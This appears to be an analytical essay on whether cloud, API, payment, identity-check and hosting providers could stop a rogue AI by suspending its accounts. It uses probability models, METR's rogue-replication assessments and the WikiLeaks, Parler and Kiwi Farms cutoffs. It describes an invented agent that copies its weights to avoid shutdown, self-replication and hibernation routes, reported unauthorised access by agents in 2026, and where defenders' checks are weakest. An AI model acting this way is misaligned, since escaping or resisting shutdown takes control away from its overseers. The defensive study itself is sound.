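# Suspendable outside services as a check on a misaligned AI: cloud, API access, payments, identity checks and hosting

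## What an AI outside its developer's control would need from other companies

A rogue AI is an AI system that keeps running and acting outside the control of its developer and operators, against their intentions. How to switch off such a system is an old worry in AI safety. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* gives the usual reason, which is that a strong AI system runs across many computers and can't be stopped by turning off a single server. But nearly all of those computers would belong to somebody, and an AI that has just escaped its developer's control would own no hardware. It would have to rent machines, pay for them and reach them over a network, and the companies that sell these services can stop selling them.

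A copy of an AI model running outside its developer's control might keep its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a server in a data centre. It would rent the server through an account with a cloud company, pay with a card or cryptocurrency, and act on the world through an internet connection. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, describes an invented scenario in which an agent inside an AI laboratory recognises that a coming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. The agent uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. It later pays for more computing from cryptocurrency accounts that it has filled with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws. The cloud company, the owner of the credentials, the firms that pay the bounties and whoever turns the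 cryptocurrency into server time could each refuse to deal with the agent.

A provider suspends an account when it withdraws service from it, by its own choice or under an order. A substitute is another way to get the same service afterwards. The value of suspension to defenders depends almost entirely on how good the substitutes are.

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* tests whether an AI can self-replicate, meaning start working copies of itself on other computers. It divides the task into four parts: the AI must obtain its weights, get them running on new machines, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access to those machines while staying out of human control. The developer's own security protects the weights, but the other three parts depend largely on other people's machines and money.

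### The five services and how each one stops

**Cloud compute.** Compute means the processors, memory and power needed to run or train an AI model. The large suppliers include Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how such companies can turn off one workload, reduce the compute available to a customer, or shut the customer out entirely. One of its examples is disabling an AI system that behaves like a computer worm.

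Suspension has different effects at different cloud companies. When Google Cloud suspends a project, it shuts down the running workloads and locks users out. After nine months it marks the project for deletion, which follows about 30 days later. Google normally warns the owner first, but may skip the warning if a violation creates a security emergency. According to Microsoft's *Azure subscription states*, a disabled Azure subscription loses its virtual machines, but Microsoft keeps the storage readable for up to 90 days before permanently deleting the subscription. In an older answer to *do aws still charge if your account is suspended* on Amazon's support forum, David C wrote that a suspended customer loses access to its servers and data, but that AWS does not immediately terminate servers already running. If this is still true, a copy of an AI could keep running for a while inside a suspended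 account, and a defender would also have to ask AWS to terminate the server.

Weights stored in a cloud account remain there after the account is suspended. AWS gives customers 30 days to reinstate a suspended account before closing it, then waits another 60 days before making the closure permanent and deleting the content. This delay helps investigators, but it also helps anyone who gets the account back. Google's and Amazon's guidance on suspended accounts includes many such time limits, but no figure for the one that would matter most here, the time between the decision to suspend and the last computation.

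**API access** is the use of a model or service over the network through an account, without holding the model itself. The supplier is the model's developer or a cloud company that serves the model to customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic can throttle, suspend or terminate an organisation's access when it breaks the usage policy, but has not published its criteria in full. The supplier cuts off access by refusing the next request, so the effect can be very quick. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping the company's internal research jobs, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It does not cover customer accounts, but *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI's external service is more centralised and already has systems for taking a model down.

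The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes the absence of independent results. The same article says the surrounding program may keep running after such a stop, but without further output from the model. A script that the AI had already started somewhere else would presumably keep running too. The 35 seconds also exclude the time people take to decide to stop the model. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that in September 2026 a reviewer at OpenAI acknowledged an alert about a research run that had got around its internet restrictions, and staff shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

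A payment rail is a system that moves money, such as a card network, bank transfer or cryptocurrency. Card issuers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can decline a transfer or freeze a balance, but this stops computers only later, when a bill goes unpaid. Microsoft disables Azure subscriptions over a past-due bill, expired credit or an exceeded card limit. Google Cloud can suspend a billing account for missed payments or suspected fraud, which stops every resource attached to it. A payment block is therefore slow, but it can stop many services at once. It is also easy to undo if the customer has a second source of money. AWS normally restores services within minutes when a customer suspended for debt pays the full amount by credit card. A user can also hold cryptocurrency without an account at any company, in which case the companies able to intervene are the exchanges and the merchants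 that accept the coins.

**Identity verification.** Providers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, before or during service. They run the checks themselves or hire a specialist firm. In its tests, the AI Security Institute treats signing up for a cloud account and passing a KYC check as separate hurdles. Signing up requires a working email address and a phone that receives text messages. The Institute's simple KYC check requires a selfie and an identity document with a matching photograph, which is meant to tie the account to an actual person.

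To suspend an identity check, a provider stops accepting the customer's earlier verification and asks for a new one. Google, for instance, may want documents or a verification code before it restores a suspended billing account. Every server stays up until the provider acts on a failed check. Identity checks are attractive to defenders because one kind of check could control access to many services. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests strong know-your-customer (KYC) checks, or proof that the customer is human, for cloud companies, online financial services and work platforms such as Upwork. Several proposals would make such checks a legal duty for cloud providers.

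**Hosting, domain names and routing.** A hosting company keeps a site or program online, a registrar sells its domain name, and network operators carry its traffic. If the host withdraws, the site or program goes down. If the registrar withdraws, the domain name stops working, but the server still answers at its IP address. If a network operator drops the traffic, the machine keeps running, but part of the internet can't reach it. Suspension can be slow; after a customer's account closes, AWS sends daily notices for five days before it suspends the domain names registered there. Losing these services can seriously disrupt a public website, as it did the forum Kiwi Farms in 2022. An AI that only makes outgoing connections doesn't need a domain name, so the registrar probably has the least power over it of the companies in this list.

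### Calling a model and holding one

Unlike the AI described at the start, many agents do not have their own weights. They are programs that send text to a model on someone else's computers and act on what comes back, so they depend on API access for all of their intelligence. The company that runs the model can by itself stop such an agent by refusing its requests, wherever the rest of the program runs. The agent could switch to a different model, but that model might be weaker and might not have the same aims.

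An AI that holds its own weights has no such supplier, but it needs suitable compute, which could come from anyone. Two papers disagree about how restrictive that requirement is. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) lists hardware among the extra barriers a rogue frontier model would face, because the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more of it. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes frontier models as relatively small and says it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous one could run on a cluster of machines that nobody monitors.

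A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte of memory for the parameters alone. A common type of AI server, with eight Nvidia H100 chips of 80 gigabytes each, has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two of these servers with a fast link between them, or newer chips. Many companies own that much hardware, but hardly any households do. The two papers are therefore partly compatible, because the model is too large to run on a hijacked laptop, but the servers it needs could sit unnoticed in a private server room. Suspension can constrain the AI for as long as it has to rent such machines from companies that are willing to look at what their customers do. It would be less effective if smaller models reached the same ability, and it is already less effective against open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's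 permission.

### Whose account it is

Who can suspend an account depends on who opened it. If the AI opened it under an invented name, the provider and any payment company that handles its charges are the ones who can close it. There is no real customer to notice strange charges or complain, so the provider has to find the account on its own or through a tip.

A human helper might instead lend the AI an account. The account is in a real person's name, so it would pass an identity check. But the helper can change their mind, and an employer or a court can reach them. The closest available evidence is about ordinary office agents that work under an employee's login. Security software treats such an agent as an authorised user doing an authorised task, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Lets Security Teams Kill Rogue AI Agents*. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 professionals, only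 11% said that they automatically block an agent that steps outside its job. Companies chose to deploy those agents, so the figure measures slack supervision rather than deliberate help. Shared ownership is a further difficulty, because at Google Cloud disabling one owner does not suspend a resource that has another active owner. A defender therefore has to act against the project or the billing account rather than a person.

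If an AI uses a stolen account, the account's owner can cut off its access and has every reason to. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports on criminals who run AI models at the expense of companies they have broken into. In one case they made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Investigators at Google think that outages at Jet Night, an underground service that resells stolen access, probably happened because victims discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys. Revoking a key does disable it, but Jet Night announced several outages, which suggests that it kept coming back, and some of the intruders had created extra accounts inside their victims' systems. Eight hours of access could also give an AI enough time to prepare its next move.

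### Two expectations

All this supports two opposite expectations. The first is that a rogue AI would be easy to stop, at least early on. It would need several services at once, each from a company that has terms of service and can cut off service, and losing any one may be enough to stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules on AI hardware, classes the suspension of cloud accounts as currently deployable, while most of the more sophisticated mechanisms built into chips remain theoretical.

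On the other expectation, suspension would inconvenience an AI but not stop it, because an AI with copies in several places would lose one and keep running. The same survey says the main weakness is that customers can move to providers in less regulated countries, and that privately owned hardware is out of reach altogether. *The Closing Window* expects that shutting down a dangerous and self-sufficient model after its release could be extraordinarily difficult, and cites a RAND report that even considered electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. Defenders might not know whether they had succeeded, because a surviving AI would probably keep quiet, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The paper says that only replacing the affected network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, and it considers such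 a replacement unlikely unless the damage had been close to existential.

People who hold these views are often imagining different moments. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes both. Shutdown is relatively straightforward while the AI is confined to data centres, but may not be feasible once it has spread widely over personal computers. The open questions are how long the AI would stay confined to data centres and whether providers could close its accounts faster than it could replace them. A simple probability model can make the second question more precise.

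Nobody has yet fought a rogue AI by cutting off its suppliers, so the evidence is mostly indirect. It consists of theory, past cutoffs of people and organisations, the measured effects of takedowns of criminal networks, sanctions records, studies of identity checks, tests of AI systems, the law on emergency orders and scenario exercises. The closest cases are the 2026 incidents, summarised in Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, in which models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic accessed real computer systems without authorisation during research or security evaluations. Those agents were working in tests that people had set up, and did not have to keep themselves running on rented servers. Banned forums and fraud rings did have to find new suppliers, but they needed far less computing power than a frontier model does, and the people behind them could be arrested.

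## When the power to suspend a service is enough to stop its user

Closing an AI's account stops the AI only if it needs the service and has few substitutes for it. Providers must also know which accounts belong to the AI and close them faster than it can move to others.

An AI can use a service without needing it. It may advertise its work through a domain name and still run without one, and if it has paid for three months of server time, it can do without its bank account until the next bill. But an agent that doesn't have its own weights needs API access at every step.

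A suspended AI can switch only to suppliers that would accept it as a customer, and these may be far fewer than the suppliers in the market. Switching also takes time. The weights of the top open models come to about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*, and would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. OpenAI's staff took about as long to stop their runaway research run by hand. An AI that already had a copy at another provider would not need to transfer anything.

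Suspending an account quickly helps only once someone has detected the threat. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* warns that containment may not work if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Defenders also have to identify the right target. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, attribution of the attack emerged as a key need because participants needed it to shape the international response. A cloud company only has to tell the AI's accounts from everyone else's, but this can also be hard. Suppose that one of its million customers is a rogue AI, and that its test wrongly flags one customer in a thousand. The test would flag about a thousand innocent customers along with the AI. The company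 would probably want to investigate before closing any accounts, which would give the AI more time.

### Cutting off and watching

A company that can cut an AI off can usually also watch it. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how governments use both powers against one another through economic networks. Many of these networks have hubs, a few members through which most of the traffic passes. A government with authority over a hub can collect the information that flows through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise others' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

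Hubs form without anyone planning them as weapons. New members of a network tend to connect to members that already have many connections, and a service such as a card network becomes more valuable to each user as others join. A rival has to persuade many users to switch at once, so anyone who loses access to the hub has no comparable alternative. One of the study's main cases is the financial messaging that banks use to arrange international transfers.

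This theory fits some of an AI's suppliers better than others. Farrell and Newman exclude commodity markets that have many suppliers and need no shared infrastructure, and the market for renting ordinary servers is fairly close to that. A customer can switch cloud companies without anyone else switching, but a new card network is useless until shops accept it. Payments are therefore the more natural chokepoint, at least for an AI that can't pay in cryptocurrency.

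Powerful AI servers are scarce for a different reason. Relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power, as *The Closing Window* notes, and a small number of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. But a chipmaker can't switch off the chips it has already sold by refusing new orders, and those chips are considerably harder to track. Control over manufacturing could limit what a rogue AI can buy later, but it wouldn't affect a server the AI already rents.

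To use a hub, a government also needs the authority to direct it. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States and its allies could use financial hubs both to gather information and to cut other states out, as long as they agreed. On the internet, the United States could oblige companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they cut other states out. This gap matters less at first when the target is a rogue AI, because a provider can close an account under its own terms of service, but it matters a great deal if the provider refuses.

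Sanctions and the suspension of an AI also differ in their aim. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines such interdependence in terms of the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its position in a network. A government under sanctions can change its policy to regain access, so even a partial cutoff may succeed if it is expensive enough. Defenders would probably want a rogue AI to stop running rather than bargain with it, so the cutoff would have to be complete enough to stop it.

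A provider has to leave an account open to watch it, which gives the AI more time to earn money or copy itself. But closing the account ends the observation and reveals to the AI that somebody has found it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on what investigators could learn about the AI's other accounts.

### Why the scarcest layer decides

A simple model, using assumed numbers rather than estimates, illustrates how much substitutes matter. Suppose an AI needs three kinds of service, or layers, such as compute, payments and hosting. It survives as long as each layer has at least one supplier open to it, so defenders can stop it by closing any one layer completely.

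Suppose also that each supplier closes the AI's account with probability q, independently of the others. All the suppliers in a layer have to act before the layer closes, so a layer of k suppliers closes with probability q^k and stays open with probability 1 − q^k. If the layers have k₁, k₂ and k₃ suppliers, the defenders' chance of stopping the AI is

1 − (1 − q^k₁) × (1 − q^k₂) × (1 − q^k₃).

If q = 0.9 and the three layers have 20, 5 and 2 suppliers, they close with probabilities of about 0.12, 0.59 and 0.81. The chance that all three stay open is 0.88 × 0.41 × 0.19, or about 0.07, so the defenders stop the AI about 93% of the time. With 20 suppliers in every layer, they stop it only about 32% of the time.

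| Suppliers in the three layers | Chance that each supplier acts | Chance of stopping the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 5, 2 | 90% | 93% |
| 20, 5, 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 20, 5, 20 | 90% | 68% |
| 20, 20, 20 | 90% | 32% |
| 20, 5, 2 | 50% | 27% |

Most of the defenders' success in the first row comes from the layer with two suppliers, which alone would stop the AI 81% of the time. Adding a third supplier to that layer lowers the defenders' chance of success by about three percentage points, while adding a twenty-first to the largest layer lowers it by about a tenth of a point. An AI would therefore gain most by finding one more company in the layer with the fewest suppliers. Defenders would lose little by ignoring layers with many suppliers.

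The last row shows that having few suppliers is not enough if they are unreliable. For an even chance of closing a layer with two suppliers, the defenders need each one to act about 71% of the time, and with 20 suppliers they need about 97%.

An average can also overstate the chance of closing a layer when one supplier never acts. If 19 suppliers always act and the twentieth never does, the average is 95% and the formula gives the layer a 36% chance of closing, but the true chance is zero. A single hosting company whose business model is to ignore complaints can keep the whole hosting layer open.

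The weakest assumption is probably that suppliers decide independently. Companies in the same business read the same warnings and watch what their competitors do. If all 20 suppliers in a layer act together or not at all, the layer closes 90% of the time instead of 12%. Partial agreement also helps a lot. If a good warning circulates in 80% of cases, and each supplier acts with probability 0.98 after a warning and 0.58 without one, the average is still 0.9, but the layer of 20 closes about 53% of the time.

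Correlation between layers has the opposite effect. The defenders need only one closed layer, so it helps if payment companies can catch an AI that cloud companies have missed. If every supplier in every layer relies on the same signal, missing that signal leaves every layer open, and the chance of stopping the AI is 90%, slightly lower than in the first row of the table. If suppliers agree within each of the three layers but the layers detect the AI separately, the chance rises to 99.9%.

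These calculations assume that all the suppliers suspend service at once. An AI that loses its accounts one by one could use the remaining ones to open replacements.

### How fast copies appear and disappear

Time matters more if the AI can self-replicate. Suppose that each running copy starts new copies at an average rate of b per day, and that providers cut off each copy at an average rate of d per day, independently of the rest. This is a birth–death process, which biologists use to model small populations. The numbers below are again only illustrative.

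Let x be the probability that one copy and all its descendants eventually disappear. The next event in the copy's life is either a cutoff, with probability d/(b + d), or a replication, with probability b/(b + d). After a replication there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which happens with probability x². This gives

x = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)] × x².

The solutions are x = 1 and x = d/b. If b is no greater than d, extinction is certain. Otherwise its probability is d/b for a single copy, and (d/b)^n for a population that starts with n copies.

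With b = 0.10 and d = 0.08, a copy replicates about every 10 days and lasts 12.5 days on average. The population grows on average, but a line that starts from a single copy still has a 0.8 chance of dying out, because many lines end early. With ten copies, the chance that all the lines die out is only about 0.11. Defenders therefore have most of their advantage very early, when a few lucky suspensions can eliminate every copy, and they lose it quickly if detection is late.

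Defenders in this example would have to cut a copy's average life from 12.5 days to 10 to make extinction certain, and even then it can be slow. When both rates are 0.10, a population that starts with ten copies has only about a 35% chance of being gone after 90 days.

Real copies would not be independent in the way the model assumes, because they would run the same or similar weights and might share a payment account or a recognisable pattern of network traffic. Suppose that each day there is a 1% chance that investigators find such a shared trait, and that providers can then close every copy at once. The AI then has at most a 37% chance of lasting 100 days and less than a 3% chance of lasting a year, whether it has ten copies or ten thousand. Without the shared trait, ten copies had an 89% chance of never dying out. Additional copies protect the AI against suspensions that hit one copy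 at a time, but not against a cutoff that reaches all of them, and they may make the shared trait easier to find.

The best argument for watching an account before closing it is that investigators may find a trait that exposes the AI's other copies. The copy being watched keeps running in the meantime. The approach fails if the copies stop sharing the trait, or if some provider can't or won't act on it. If the copies communicate, the first suspension may also warn the others to change their behavior.

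### METR's rogue replication threat model

The dispute over rogue AIs that sustain themselves is largely about these two rates. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI agents, published its rogue replication threat model in November 2024. It describes agents outside human control that earn money, largely by fraud, and spend it on processors to run more copies. METR argued that such agents could find processors without relying on the largest cloud companies, and that the authorities would struggle to shut down copies spread over many small clusters. It saw no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. But the threat model's authors disagreed about how large the population of rogue agents could become, and METR gave the work a lower priority.

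*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post also from 2024, puts the case more strongly. It argues that if a processor costs a dollar an hour and an AI can keep earning that much, the AI can pay for its own survival and spend any extra income on more copies until their number levels off. The post predicts that such an AI would be "unkillable". Even rebooting every cloud provider would not be enough, because the agent could hibernate on local computers and people could download the model and start it again.

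A hibernating copy is a problem for the replication model because providers can't stop it by suspending accounts it isn't using. However, the copy does no work while it hibernates.

One reply to the post rejects the threat model for AIs of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability. Such AIs would live at the fringes of human society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. To remain relevant, they would have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI laboratories, with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend serious money, they would also have to fool law enforcement. Meanwhile, people would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them misaligned and working on very sensitive tasks. The writer finds these models much more worrying, but accepts that superintelligent systems could do everything the threat model requires.

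In the replication model, the reply implies that the copying rate b falls and the loss rate d rises as the population grows. A larger population spends more, is easier to notice, and has to bid for scarce processors. Lawful AIs that offer the same work more cheaply would also reduce its income. The population might then settle at a size where new copies only replace lost ones.

Both sides could be partly right, since providers might keep rogue AIs out of most of the world's computing power and still never find the last few dozen servers. The danger would then depend on what a small population of rogue AIs can do. *The Closing Window* allows that some self-replicating systems might spread widely while still being far from able to cause large-scale harm. The reply's argument is strongest when a rogue AI wants to compete with the leading laboratories. It is weaker when the AI only wants to persist,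 or when the laboratories slow down because of the danger and so become easier to keep up with. A world that could agree on such a slowdown could probably also agree to restrict sales of compute, though those restrictions might be harder to enforce against an AI than against a company with human employees.

The scarcity of processors may not last either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* points out that smaller open-weight models are improving quickly. A capable system might also reduce the hardware it needs through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. More suppliers could host a copy that needs less hardware.

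METR returned to rogue replication, despite its lower priority, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It listed rogue replication as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover, along with the automation of AI research. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 42 minutes. An aggressive extrapolation put the figure for OpenAI's models at 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for rogue replication. It estimated that an expert would need more than 20 hours just to set up a system that keeps a language model running through hardware failures, and it expected agents to fail at such tasks more often than not.

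METR also observed that agents did worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. It thought agents would need to be much more reliable to evade law enforcement and fraud prevention teams, and so judged them unlikely to be able to acquire, maintain and defend the necessary resources within the next six months. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, and METR relied on several of the company's assurances without verifying them. The six months ended in spring 2026, so the judgement doesn't cover later models.

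METR's next assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), was less reassuring. METR examined whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not make them highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not hide a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. They were significantly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary than at engineering work whose results were easy to check.

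The companies could redact private information about themselves and could leave the exercise silently before approving its release, although they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. A more important limit here is that the agents ran inside the companies that developed them, where a single company controls the machines, the accounts and the network. If an AI were running on rented servers elsewhere, defenders would first have to find it and then persuade several companies to act. The agents' weakness at stealth would still be a disadvantage outside, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

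## Three infrastructure cutoffs: WikiLeaks, Parler and Kiwi Farms

Several times, companies have cut off the same website within days or weeks of one another, though these sites were run by people rather than by an AI. Three of the best-known are WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, the social network Parler, and Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass individuals. All three came back online, one after a few hours and another after five weeks, and the service whose loss hurt most was not the same for all three.

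### WikiLeaks, December 2010

WikiLeaks began releasing secret American diplomatic cables at the end of November 2010. According to *The weakest link* (Watters, 2010), it had by then moved its site to Amazon's servers, presumably to cope with the traffic. Amazon removed the site on 1 December, shortly after Senator Joe Lieberman condemned the company for hosting it. Amazon cited its terms of service and questioned whether WikiLeaks owned the documents and could promise that publishing them would injure nobody. Tableau Software, whose tools WikiLeaks used to make charts of the cables, deleted the charts on 1 or 2 December (reports differ).

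Late on Thursday WikiLeaks also lost EveryDNS, the company that directed visitors from the name wikileaks.org to the right server. EveryDNS said that attackers were flooding WikiLeaks with traffic, and *WikiLeaks dropped by domain name provider* (2010) quotes its statement that these attacks threatened the rest of its network, which served about 500,000 other customers. EveryDNS had no complaint about the documents, so the case shows that a supplier can drop a customer because keeping it puts other customers' service at risk.

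The site was down for several hours. By Friday it was back at a Swiss address, wikileaks.ch, as the news agency AFP reported in *WikiLeaks accuses 'cowardly' Amazon of lying* (2010). Supporters also put up copies of the site, known as mirrors, and WikiLeaks counted more than a thousand within a few weeks. James Cowie of Renesys, a company that monitored the internet, told eWeek that "the harder you hit them, the bigger they get". Readers could use any copy because the cables were a fixed set of files.

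Cowie was right about the files, but mirrors couldn't collect donations for WikiLeaks. PayPal stopped serving WikiLeaks late on Friday 3 December, and Visa and MasterCard had done the same by the following Wednesday, according to MPR News' *Hackers strike at MasterCard to support WikiLeaks* (2010). The Swiss bank PostFinance also froze an account. International Business Times reported that PayPal, Visa and MasterCard handled most donations to internet organisations of this kind.

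In October 2011 WikiLeaks said that the payment blockade had cut its revenue by 95%, and it suspended publishing to raise money. WikiLeaks was appealing for donations when it gave that figure. The figure probably overstates the blockade's effect, because donations would have fallen somewhat anyway after the exceptional publicity of 2010. Even so, a much smaller loss would have hurt WikiLeaks more than a few hours offline.

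One of the payment companies lost in court. Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, had refused to process donations that DataCell collected for WikiLeaks. In April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court upheld an order that Valitor resume the service or pay a fine of 800,000 krónur a day. The ruling was based on Valitor's contract with DataCell, and it opened one route for donations more than two years after the first payment companies withdrew.

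### Parler, January 2021

Parler was popular with supporters of Donald Trump, and rioters used it heavily around the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores within days. On 9 January AWS told Parler it would suspend all services at the end of the next day, and the site went dark during the night of 10–11 January. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021) sets out this sequence. Parler claimed 15 million accounts at the time.

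John Matze, Parler's chief executive, expected the site to be offline for a week at most. In a message that Gruber (2021) reproduces, he told users that Parler had never relied on Amazon's proprietary technology and that many providers were competing for its business. A day later, in an interview that The Desk (2021) reported, he admitted that every vendor he spoke to was refusing to work with Parler if Apple and Google did not approve of it. Parler's email and text-message suppliers and its lawyers had all left on the same day. Reuters' *Parler CEO says social media app, favored by Trump supporters, may not return* adds the payment company Stripe, a database supplier and the workplace messaging service Slack to the list.

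According to Gizmodo, Matze said that Parler's software and data were ready and that only a lack of willing suppliers kept it offline. He was in a legal dispute with Amazon and had reason to blame the large companies. But he had also been wrong in public about how easily he could find a new host, which makes his explanation more credible. If he was right, Parler's suppliers behaved like the correlated suppliers in the probability model. The smaller companies followed a public decision by Apple, Google and Amazon, without anyone having to warn or order them.

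Parler sued Amazon on 11 January and asked the court to restore its hosting while the case went on. It argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused on 21 January, because another clause let AWS suspend a customer immediately on notice, and Parler had not denied that some of its users' posts broke AWS's rules. Parler also said the cutoff threatened it with extinction. The judge made no finding on that, but noted that Parler had admitted damages could compensate for much of the harm.

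Parler had lawyers, a contract and millions of customers, and it still could not get its servers back quickly. An AI that had opened an account under an invented name would be in a weaker position. A person who had lent the AI an account could at least go to court, but would probably lose under terms like Amazon's.

While the case went on, Parler had only a bare-bones web page, which it ran through a Russian-owned service (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*). The full site returned on 15 February, five weeks after it went down, with a new host, SkySilk, a smaller company near Los Angeles. The site ran "at a snail's pace", accepted no new users and did not seem to work on phones, according to WHYY's *After weeks of being offline, Parler finds a new web host*.

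While Parler was offline, its users stayed active on other fringe social networks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people who had agreed to let the Nielsen Company track their browsing. It compared 344 people who had spent more than three minutes on Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks instead. It measured how each group's habits changed after the shutdown and treated the difference between the two changes as the effect of the cutoff.

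On an average day, the cutoff made Parler's users 17.6 percentage points less likely to visit Parler on a phone and 15.9 points more likely to visit other fringe networks. On desktop computers, they were 7.4 points less likely to visit Parler and 10.9 points more likely to visit the other networks. The net effect on their overall use of fringe networks was too small to distinguish from zero. This result assumes that Parler's users and the comparison group would otherwise have changed in the same way. Their earlier trends ran in parallel, but the assumption is risky for a month as unusual as January 2021.

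An AI that works for itself has no users to lose in this way, so the more relevant finding is that activity on Parler itself nearly stopped. Because users moved elsewhere, the companies achieved little if they wanted less extreme content online, but they succeeded at once if they wanted Parler off their own systems.

The cutoff also changed how Parler behaved. When it came back, it promised to remove posts that incited violence, and *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that toxic language from existing users fell after the company tightened its rules. Parler could bargain because its suppliers objected to something it could give up, whereas a rogue AI probably could not bargain.

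Parler closed in April 2023, this time because its new owner, Starboard, chose to shut it down. Starboard said that no reasonable person still thought a Twitter clone just for conservatives was a viable business, according to Subscription Insider's *Social Media Platform Parler Purchased and Promptly Shut Down* (2023). The site was still offline in December, when Fortune's *Right-wing social media Parler, shuttered for 8 months, plans relaunch* (2023) reported plans to revive it. Parler had lost five weeks to the earlier cutoff while it was claiming a million downloads a day, so it may well have missed its best chance to grow. But two years of competition and the sale of Twitter to a more sympathetic owner came between the cutoff and the closure.

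### Kiwi Farms, 2022

The evidence on Kiwi Farms is much better, because Cambridge researchers were already collecting its posts when companies began to drop it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) describes what was then probably the most extensive industry effort to remove a website.

Kiwi Farms had been losing suppliers for years, but this had not reduced overall activity on the forum. Hundreds of companies that rent out virtual servers banned it between 2014 and 2019, and Mastercard, Visa and PayPal banned it in 2016. In 2021 DreamHost stopped registering its domain name, but gave it 14 days to find another registrar.

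In August 2022 a Kiwi Farms member made a false report to the police in London, Ontario, who sent armed officers to the home of a Canadian transgender activist. On 22 August she started a campaign to make companies drop the forum, mainly Cloudflare, which protected it against floods of hostile traffic (distributed denial-of-service, or DDoS, attacks). Cloudflare first defended its neutrality, then withdrew its protection twelve days after the campaign began, citing an immediate threat to human life. It said it had contacted the police in several countries but the legal process was too slow.

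| Date in 2022 | Withdrawal or recovery | Effect on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 27–28 August | Network operators discard its traffic | Almost no activity for two days |
| 3 September | Cloudflare ends its protection | Activity falls about 20%; the forum stays up at a Russian address |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard, a Russian competitor of Cloudflare, withdraws | The Russian address goes down |
| 15 September | DiamWall, a third protection company, withdraws | Every address is down by 18 September |
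| 19–26 September | None | Completely offline |
| 27 September | First recovery | About a month of stable service |
| 23–29 October | Zayo and other large networks block it | Completely offline |
| 30 October | Second recovery | Mostly stable, with a 70% drop after blocking on 22 December |

The October withdrawals were unusual because Zayo, Lumen, Arelion and GTT are Tier-1 networks, among the roughly 15 operators that carry traffic across the internet's backbone. When one of them refuses to carry a site's traffic, a large part of the internet can lose access to it.

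Vu, Hutchings and Anderson used 10.1 million forum posts from 2013 to the end of 2022, 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, estimates of visits to six of its web addresses, and posts from a rival forum, Lolcow Farm. They split the second half of 2022 at 3 September, the day Cloudflare withdrew, and tested whether activity was lower afterwards. The effect size for the number of posts was −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the data points are days, a randomly chosen day after the split had fewer posts than a randomly chosen day before it about 94% of the time. Lolcow Farm, which had not lost its suppliers, showed no significant change, so a general slump in such forums is an unlikely explanation.

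That test includes the weeks when the site was down, so it can't by itself show a lasting decline. But after the second recovery, posts, threads, active users and traffic were still at about half their previous level. During the outages many users had moved to Telegram, where there were at times more messages than there had been posts on the forum, but they went back quickly once the forum returned.

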